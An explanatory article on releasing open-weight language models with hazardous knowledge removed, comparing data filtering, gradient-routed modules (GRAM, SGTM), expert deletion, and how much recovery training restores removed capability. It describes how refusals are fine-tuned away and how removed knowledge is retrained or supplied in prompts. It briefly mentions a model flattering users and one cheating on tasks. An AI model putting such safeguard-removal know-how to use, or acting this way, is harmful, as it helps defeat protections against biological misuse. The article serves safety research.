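# Releasing AI model weights openly with the hazardous parts withheld

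## What is withheld when a model is released openly without its hazardous parts?

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the network turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, the program and enough computing power can run the model.

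Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Microsoft (2026), in a letter supporting open release, describes an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own machines. Startups and universities can then build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and outside researchers can test it directly. But the rare person who wants help with a pathogen gets the same file as everyone else.

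In 2026 researchers proposed that developers publish a model's weights only after removing the parts that hold dangerous knowledge, with advanced virology as the usual example. The result would be a stripped release, an open-weight release from which the developer has left out or deleted a hazardous capability or component. How much this achieves depends on the method of removal, and the available methods differ considerably.

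### How knowledge gets into the weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers feed the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust its weights slightly after each batch so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). In ordinary training, developers don't choose where the network stores that knowledge. Each adjustment can change weights throughout the network, so knowledge about viruses ends up in the same weights as knowledge about grammar and cooking.

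Fine-tuning follows pretraining and adjusts the model in the same way, but on far less data. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. It is much cheaper than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it. For example, a hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records, but someone else can fine-tune the model to stop declining those requests.

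Publication is also permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A developer who regrets an open release can still slow the spread by halting downloads, or make the model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer one, but neither measure affects the copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists both measures.

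### Why refusals and filters do not bind someone who holds the weights

A company that hosts its own model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block anything dangerous. Users sometimes find a wording that gets past both safeguards (a "jailbreak"), but they cannot switch either one off.

Users who run a model on their own computer can remove its safeguards. A classifier is a separate program, which they can choose not to run. Refusals are trained into the weights, but a little more fine-tuning removes them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, undoing current protective fine-tuning takes dozens of training examples and minutes of work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models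 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the guardrails. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that hundreds of these variants derive from gpt-oss alone.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call refusals and classifiers "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has" in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their employer, the consulting and research firm AE Studio, says the usual approach amounts to "asking the model nicely not to use" that knowledge.

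*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared the dangerous capabilities of open-weight models in biochemistry and cyberattack with their safeguards in place and with them removed. The models came from two families and ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size, which is a problem for anyone who relies on refusals, because removing them exposes more dangerous capability in larger models.

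Developers have learned from this to test a model as a hostile user could modify it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level for biology. Whatever one thinks of that threshold, OpenAI was right to test the model in this form.

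### Suppressing a capability and removing it

Refusal training suppresses a capability but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. A capability has been removed only if the weights do not contain that knowledge at all. Users may not be able to tell which was done, because in both cases they ask about virology and get nothing useful.

Further training can distinguish a suppressed capability from a missing one. If a small amount of text on the subject restores the capability to its old level, most of it was still in the model. Roland and colleagues tested this on models of 800 million parameters, training each on the same sample of about half a million tokens from the withheld subject. Some of the models had gone through unlearning, in which a developer alters a finished model so that it no longer shows a capability it has already learned. These models seemed to lack the capability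 at first, but recovered to nearly the level of a model trained on everything. Models that had never seen the withheld text improved much less. Unlearning, at least in the version they tried, is therefore a form of suppression, as refusals are.

A model released without knowledge of virology can still be taught it. Casper and colleagues argue that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, a user can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a developer can at most hope to make this burdensome. Further training to restore what the developer withheld is called recovery training, and the computing, data and skill it takes are the recovery cost. Withholding the hazardous parts imposes some recovery cost, and much of the argument about such releases is about how much.

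Residual capability is what the model can still do in the hazardous field after removal. It is seldom zero, because a model with a good general knowledge of biology can work some things out. Roland and colleagues note that their larger models were still better in absolute terms at the withheld subjects than their smaller ones, even though they were further behind a fully trained model of the same size.

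### Three ways to withhold something

The most direct method is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them. Casper and colleagues cite a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. In joint work with EleutherAI and Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training.

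Still, filtering has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that it sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological-risk topics in some experiments, but that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss failed. It seems to work well for entire scientific fields and poorly for narrow topics or general dispositions such as toxicity. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason an open release was safe, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute tested filtering on models of proteins and found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

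When a developer filters hazardous documents out of the training data, no complete version of the model exists to be stolen. The discarded documents still exist, often in ordinary scientific journals. A developer who also wants to sell a virology-capable model to vetted laboratories has to train a second one on unfiltered data, which means paying for pretraining twice and creating a complete version that could be stolen.

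Removable modules are meant to avoid the expense of a second training run. The developer trains on the hazardous text, but in a way that puts most of what the network learns from it into a reserved set of parameters, the removable module. The developer deletes this module before publication and releases only the general-purpose core. Roland and colleagues used one training run to produce a model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each module can be on or off, so the model has sixteen possible configurations.

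A complete version of such a model exists at least until someone destroys the module, and developers usually choose this method over filtering in order to keep that version. The module also works as soon as it is put back. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned one up from zero to full strength, the capability returned to its normal level without retraining. Anyone who obtained a developer's removed module could do the same with the published core, so the safety of the release depends partly on how securely the developer stores the module.

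The remaining method, which is older and cruder, is to withhold a working component. Many models that handle pictures or sound combine a main network with an encoder, which turns an image or a recording into numbers the network can process, and a generator, which turns the network's output back into an image or a sound. A developer worried about fake pictures can publish everything except the image generator, and one worried about voice cloning can publish a speech model without the encoder that captures a person's voice from a recording. The complete version exists here too, often running in the developer's own product.

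Unlike the other two methods, this one withholds a component of the network. The rest of the network may well retain part of the skill, because it was trained alongside that component. The method also doesn't work for virology in an ordinary language model, because knowledge of viruses isn't held in a separate component. Modular training is an attempt to put that knowledge in a component of its own.

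### The proposal and where it stands

The idea of releasing a language model with its dual-use modules deleted, meaning those for knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, comes from a paper by Roland and colleagues, who work mostly at AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic. They designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), mainly to let developers control access on their own servers, with the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. They mention open release in only one sentence, near the end of the paper. They write that the method "may also be relevant" there because deleting the dual-use modules before distribution would allow "model releases with purely beneficial capabilities".

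AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, puts it more strongly, presenting removal before release as central to the approach. It also summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Judd Rosenblatt, one of the paper's co-authors, called for the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious. In Anthropic's statement on the July 2026 dispute over open weights, he listed modular training among methods that "may be promising" and wanted pre-release testing to determine whether any of them is good enough.

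The evidence so far supports the more cautious claim. GRAM is preliminary. It has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that "we're not sure it ever will be". The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is a good proxy for usefulness but does not directly measure what someone could do with them. They also did not test what happens when a developer fine-tunes a modular model to follow instructions, as any developer would before releasing a chatbot. Fine-tuning could make the separation weaker or stronger.

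As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have released a language model with hazardous modules deleted. The closest work is an October demonstration from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which modified three existing open-weight models instead of training new ones. The models were of the "mixture-of-experts" type, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin, Ma and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer, trained the system so that text on biological hazards flowed mainly through the new experts, and then deleted them. In their scheme, the developer would publish the cut model and keep the full one for authorised users.

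On one of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the full model scored 80.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and the cut model scored 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Its general knowledge score fell by about three points. Cutting alone lowered the hazard score only to 62.9%. The rest of the drop came from a round of unlearning on the remaining parameters, so in the published part, some hazardous knowledge would be removed and some suppressed.

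Further training reveals the mixture of suppression and removal. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. A version of Qwen3.5 that had only undergone unlearning rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original's 83.2%. Their own method reached just 42.8%, the figure they put forward. But they got that result by fine-tuning the full model with the hazardous experts still attached and cutting them out afterwards, which a developer can do but a downloader cannot. When they fine-tuned a model they had already cut, which is closer to the downloader's situation, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the score from cutting alone. The result was similar for a second model, Intern-S2 (64.6% against 64.3%), but Google's Gemma 4 stopped well short, at 55.7% against 70.2%. On the first two models, further training seems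 to have undone the suppression but not the removal.

All three models were already fully public when the work began. Removing experts from a new copy doesn't change the originals people already have, so a developer who wants to withhold something this way has to remove the experts before the first release.

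## How can a capability be kept in a part of the network that can be deleted?

In the forward pass of each training step, the model reads a new batch of text and predicts each next token. The training program scores the predictions with a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. In the backward pass, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how much a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The program then adjusts all the weights at once, each according to its own gradient.

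The training program computes the gradients before it adjusts the weights, so a developer can have it ignore some of the gradients. If it sets a weight's gradient to zero whenever the batch is about virology, that weight learns nothing from virology text. If it does this for nearly all the weights, only the remaining few learn from that text, and the developer can delete them after training.

### From gradient routing to selective masking

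*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced and named this technique. In its general version, each connection has a multiplier that depends on the training text. A multiplier of 1 gives ordinary training, 0 blocks the learning signal, and values in between weaken it. The multipliers change only the backward pass. The whole network still contributes to every prediction, so the other weights can supply grammar and general knowledge, and the reserved weights need to add only what is specific to the subject.

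Their largest test used a model of 700 million parameters. They picked 20 tokens common in writing about viruses and cells, such as "genome" and "vaccine", and steered what the model learned from them towards 80 neurons (small units of computation) in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on a set of biology papers by 1.69, but it also raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, probably because the model had never had to work without them. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After that and a light attempt at recovery training, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. This difference, which appeared only after the retraining, shows that the neurons did hold virology in particular.

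Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided the damage by training the model to work without the reserved part from the start. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), sorts the training text into three groups:

- Text that a classifier confidently labels as belonging to the hazardous subject. The whole network predicts, but only the reserved weights learn.
- Text that the classifier confidently labels as something else. The program sets the reserved weights to zero before the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to predict alone, and only the rest learns.
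- Everything else. The whole network predicts and the whole network learns, as in ordinary training.

SGTM also discards the gradients of the shared weights only after the backward pass has finished. The 2024 version usually blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which distorted the gradients of other weights and still let some shared weights learn from the routed text.

The main test was to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The part reserved for biology was 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which are the units that carry information from one token to another. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two filtered models. One filter dropped only the biology articles, which left in any biology in the medical articles. The stricter filter also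 dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment, so its model lost those subjects too. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than both filtered models, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It needed about 5 to 6% more computing than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

SGTM seems to affect how a model represents a subject as well as where it stores it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, used SGTM for a different share of the training in each, and left the reserved weights in place. The models trained with more SGTM represented biology less like other subjects. After ordinary unlearning, they also lost less of their other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting, about a quarter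 as much under two of the three methods. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to delete a module and then use unlearning to remove what remains, as Jin and colleagues did.

### A training step in GRAM

The SGTM experiments each reserved one part of the network for one subject. In GRAM, Roland and colleagues gave each of several subjects its own removable module. The modules sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the neurons in each layer that process every token separately, while attention is shared. Their 800-million-parameter model has 24 layers, each with 6,400 core MLP neurons and another 640 for each of four modules. The virology module therefore runs through every layer and has 49 million parameters in total.

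Each layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

or, for short, the sum of mᵢEᵢ(h). Here h is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E₅ are the four modules. Each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose E₂ is the virology module. Setting m₂ to 0 makes its term zero, so the layer passes on what the core and any other active modules produce, and nothing from the virology module. Deleting E₂ before an open release has the same effect, and a downloader then has nothing to switch back on.

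During training, the program sets the switches according to each batch's label. For four out of five batches of general text, it runs and updates only the core, which includes attention and everything else the modules share. For the fifth, it also switches on one module, picked at random, and updates both.

When the network trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The other three modules are off, so they neither influence the prediction nor learn from it. In the backward pass, the program always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time.

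Three settings control these proportions:

- Core robustness is the chance that a random module joins in on general text, 20% in this model. It gets the core used to working with modules on or off.
- Auxiliary spread is the chance that a batch from a hazardous subject also updates the core, 50% in this model. A lower value isolates the subject better, but the core then misses whatever is generally useful in that text.
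- Auxiliary factor sets how often the program draws on each hazardous dataset. At the value of 3 used for virology, virology batches came up three times as often as the amount of text would suggest. The program drew less general text to compensate, which kept the total computing the same.

The auxiliary spread matters most for an open release. At 50%, the core, which the developer would publish, learns directly from half of the virology batches. Roland and colleagues chose that value for a model whose owner would keep all of it. A developer planning to publish the core might well choose a lower value.

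### What a compute ratio of 0.60 means

To say how much of a subject is gone, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They could simply report the difference in loss. But the loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so the same difference can represent a few hours of training or several weeks. They convert it into training time instead:

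compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. The researchers delete the virology module from a GRAM model and measure the remaining model's loss on virology text. If the baseline had the same loss at step 12,000, the ratio is 12,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.60. This means the remaining model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

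By that point the baseline had also trained on about 60% of the virology papers, so a model that scores 0.60 has lost some of its ability in virology but still has much of it. A score of zero isn't a realistic target. In the experiment on children's stories described below, models that had never seen a topic still scored 0.78 on it, because predicting a story about aliens is mostly predicting English. Deleting a module has worked if the remaining model scores about the same as a filtered model.

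The ratio can also make a small change in the loss look large. The researchers fit the baseline's progress with a curve of the form loss = A(s + s₀)^−α, where s is the number of steps and α determines how fast the loss falls. If α were 0.1 and s₀ small enough to ignore, a ratio of 0.60 would correspond to a loss only about 5% above the baseline's. But a small average increase can hide a larger increase on particular words. In the few example sentences that the researchers examined token by token, the extra loss fell mostly on specialist terms such as "viral" and "fission", and hardly at all on the words around them.

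### How deletion compares with never training on the subject

The first GRAM experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics a module each and trained a model of 26 million parameters. One test story begins with Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and a model trained without the alien stories also wrote about a robot.

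LoRA (low-rank adaptation), one of the comparison methods, adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a model whose other weights are frozen. Here the researchers trained a model on general text alone and then trained one adapter per hazardous subject, so that deleting the adapter leaves a filtered model. MaxEnt, another comparison method, is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. DEMix, a third, is an older modular design that gives each subject its own full-sized MLP and has no core MLP.

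| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The figures are compute ratios, so a good method scores high in the first two columns and low in the last. GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column. LoRA's lower score on removed topics partly reflects a weaker model, since it also did worse on general stories. DEMix failed because each of its MLPs had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories. The MaxEnt figure was measured before recovery training, which reversed nearly all of the unlearning.

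In tests with the same stories, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics when the core was closed to the four special topics. The scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89 when the core was fully open to them. A developer can therefore remove topics more thoroughly by giving up some general quality, at least in a model this small.

The second experiment used real dual-use text. The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million tokens for each of the four special subjects (roughly 0.25% each). The general material included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, because a model without the virology module might otherwise have done badly on virology simply because it had never seen a journal article. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering's results on general text, the subjects they kept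 and the subjects they removed. Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each used only as much computing as one run.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on at once. The GRAM model was as good at virology with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, whereas the LoRA model got worse at everything when all four adapters were active. This advantage matters to a company that serves many kinds of customer, but not to people who download a core with every module removed.

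For releasing a model with the hazardous parts removed, I expect LoRA to be at least as attractive as GRAM if the labels are accurate, because the published part never trains on anything labelled hazardous. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, LoRA scored 0.61 on removed subjects and 0.94 on general text, while GRAM scored 0.69 and 0.99.

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million parameters trained on about a billion tokens of general text to 5 billion parameters trained on 99 billion. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for GRAM, LoRA and filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning language in general, which it can do without the specialist text, while a large model gains more from that text and so loses more without it. Their published curves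 come from versions that kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, although they describe the trend in their blog post as one for virology.

The ratio can fall even as ability rises, because each model is compared with a baseline of its own size and the baselines improve too. Absolute ability still rose with size, and that is what matters to someone who downloads the model.

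### When half the labels are missing

All these comparisons assume that the developer knows which documents are hazardous. Developers have trillions of tokens to sort, so they have to rely on classifiers that take little compute. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Using a more lenient classifier would preserve more of the training data but leave more hazardous documents undetected.

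To test what happens when labelling misses documents, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the part that a developer would publish learns from it. GRAM switches on and updates the core and all four modules for every unlabelled batch. With every module deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. It scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

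This is surprising, because GRAM's core also learns from the unlabelled papers. The proposed explanation is absorption, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose the virology module has already learned to predict the field's vocabulary from labelled papers. When the network then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is on, and the network predicts those terms fairly well. The loss on them is therefore low, so the core receives only small gradients from them and learns little about them.

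Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect when they routed a single token, "California", to one position in a model's internal state. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed them there. DEMix showed no such effect in their tests. Its modules don't work together on a prediction, so training one module on a subject doesn't stop the others from learning it.

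Shilov and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With all masking off, they also ran Spanish text through a model trained with perfect labels. The reserved weights received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption would predict. However, the shared weights received gradients of similar strength from both languages, so gradient strength alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

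The advantage may be smaller in practice. Real classifiers miss unusual documents rather than random ones, and a module trained on typical virology papers might not absorb a paper on another subject with one dangerous passage. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to real conditions because its labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, but the model was small and the subject was biology as a whole. For the half-labelled test, Roland and colleagues also had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%. They list non-random errors among the questions for future work.

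### Limits of the evidence

Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, but two related projects also tested what their models could answer.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar method, developed at the same time as GRAM. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a candidate for later removal. Because a separate module for every article would make the model far too large, each layer instead has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article uses its own pseudo-random selection of 100 neurons from the pool, and any two articles have only one or two of these in common on average. The method doesn't block any gradients. A fact that appears in only one article ends up in that article's neurons, because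 other articles keep overwriting it in the shared ones.

When an article's neurons were turned off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. It did as well as an ordinary model on four standard tests. But keeping shared facts is a drawback for virology, where the important facts appear in many papers, so a developer would have to treat the whole field as one source. Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, and the model without the corresponding neurons matched one that had never been trained on them.

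Jin and colleagues applied the masking rule to finished models. Biology text updated only the new experts, while general text trained the original experts to work without them. On biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, and deleting them sharply lowered the models' multiple-choice scores. To check that deleting any eight experts per layer wouldn't have the same effect, the researchers deleted eight of Intern-S2's original experts at random. Its hazard score fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%, whereas deleting the eight new experts lowered it to 64.3%.

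Roland and colleagues did not test instruction tuning. Jin and colleagues' models kept much of the separation after instruction tuning, but their router could keep sending biology text to the new experts during that training. GRAM has no router and relies on labels to decide which module is on, so a developer would have to label the tuning data too, or test what happens without labels.

The other large gap is that nobody has published a test of modular pretraining at the size of a frontier model. Roland and colleagues trained each model only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the subject it kept jumped above the trend. They attributed this to a change in how the training program combined gradients, and marked on their graph where they think the true value lies. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in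 *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used gradient routing on a model of 32 billion parameters, but they did so in fine-tuning, and to remove a habit of cheating on tasks instead of a field of knowledge. Clean separation also may not be possible for every subject, because some hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with useful knowledge.

### Keeping the full version

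With good labels, deleting a module achieves about what filtering does. Its main advantage is that the developer also keeps the full model from the same training run.

GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that filtering did because Roland and colleagues wanted five versions of the model, and filtering needs a separate training run for each. The saving would be smaller for a stripped release. A developer who wants one public version and one complete version would need two runs with filtering, so modules would save about half. A developer who wants only the public version would save nothing, and would choose modules only because they still work when some labels are missing.

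A developer could also train a filtered model, publish it, and then teach a private copy virology. Doing this with LoRA takes little compute, and in the 800-million-parameter experiment it worked about as well as GRAM. But that experiment used only 40 million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues warn that LoRA adapters may be too small to hold what a model learns from much more text. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models learn a subject better during pretraining than afterwards. If that holds at larger scale, modules would be worth their extra complexity mainly to developers who have a lot of hazardous text and customers who need a model that has learned from it.

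## How much training does it take to put a removed capability back into a language model?

Someone who downloads a model with a subject removed can try to train that subject back in. Researchers have tried this on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of training text they report ranges from about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to more than 300 million. The models differ in size and in how researchers removed the subject, but much of the range comes from how long each team allowed training to run and what it counted as recovery.

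### A long attempt on filtered models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the longest attempt to restore a removed capability. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with documents on hazardous biology and some without, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been left out. The UK AI Security Institute's claim that filtering is more than ten times as effective as later defences comes from this work.

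To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. A program then searched the whole training set for those terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which were over 90% of the set, and sent the rest to a small classifier that judged whether they were about the hazardous subject. Because most documents never reached the classifier, running it took only 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

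The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. That was enough for the unfiltered model to answer half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

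On the second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Filtering did not lower scores on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

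The fine-tuning made two passes through about 150 million tokens of hazard-related text, for a total of 305 million tokens over some 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. They did worse in only one comparison, a multiple-choice test in which the researchers altered the model's internal activity instead of its weights. The same attack failed on the other version of the test, so it may have taught the model a shortcut for answering multiple-choice questions.

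The attempt lasted 10,000 steps, but that was not a point at which the models' resistance suddenly failed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as the most that full recovery takes. They estimate that one such run costs about $50, for close to ten hours on a single high-end AI chip, if a suitable dataset already exists. Pretraining the model took about 1,800 times as many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

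Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute even the relative advantage. They retested the published models and found that after a change to the weights that took little compute and didn't alter its answers, the filtered model learned the training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one. On questions held back from training, the filtered model still scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, but three runs each were too few to tell whether that difference was real. Their runs were also far shorter than the original ones, so the result doesn't show how long it takes to learn the whole subject. It does mean a developer can't treat slow recovery in one test as a guarantee.

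### When the missing information is in the prompt

A user can also skip the training and paste the missing information into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Anthropic's Claude write a question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

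Circuit breaking was more useful here, because models that had it often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. It therefore complements filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, every defence failed, alone or in combination. Shilov and colleagues expect models made with SGTM, their gradient-masking method, to have the same weakness as filtered models.

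O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. A model might still help by explaining the passage or combining it with others, but a test with one abstract per question doesn't measure that.

### Shorter attempts on modular models

Roland and colleagues ran a much smaller recovery test on GRAM, their modular method. They used half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, or 300 times fewer counting only distinct text. But they allowed up to 200 passes over the sample, so they limited the data much more tightly than the computation.

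Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering against this attempt. The models trained on children's stories give the clearest figures, although their fine-tuning sample was even smaller. Fine-tuning raised the compute ratio on the removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering and from 0.84 to 0.98 for unlearning. This closed about two-fifths of the gap to an ordinary model for GRAM and filtering, and nearly all of it for unlearning.

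Roland and colleagues say their test models "a limited adversary", and they expect that more data or computing would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. Their result is good evidence that deletion matches filtering against someone with little training text. Their training runs were all shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is unknown whether deletion would still match filtering over 300 million tokens.

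Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each one predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. An unlearned model needed 50 steps, which included 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, about seven times as many. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, and the one with the weaker filter needed 325.

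An ordinary model learns biology from about 137 million tokens in the original training set. Restoring the SGTM model took about two-thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. The SGTM model was also slightly weaker in general, which could explain part of the delay, so the researchers also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages, the SGTM model recovered at about the same pace as the one with the weaker filter.

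### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole. If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence on food poisoning, a filter for medical content must either keep that sentence or remove the gardening text too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. One version of their method kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

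The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Among models with the same medical ability, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering. The largest models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop.

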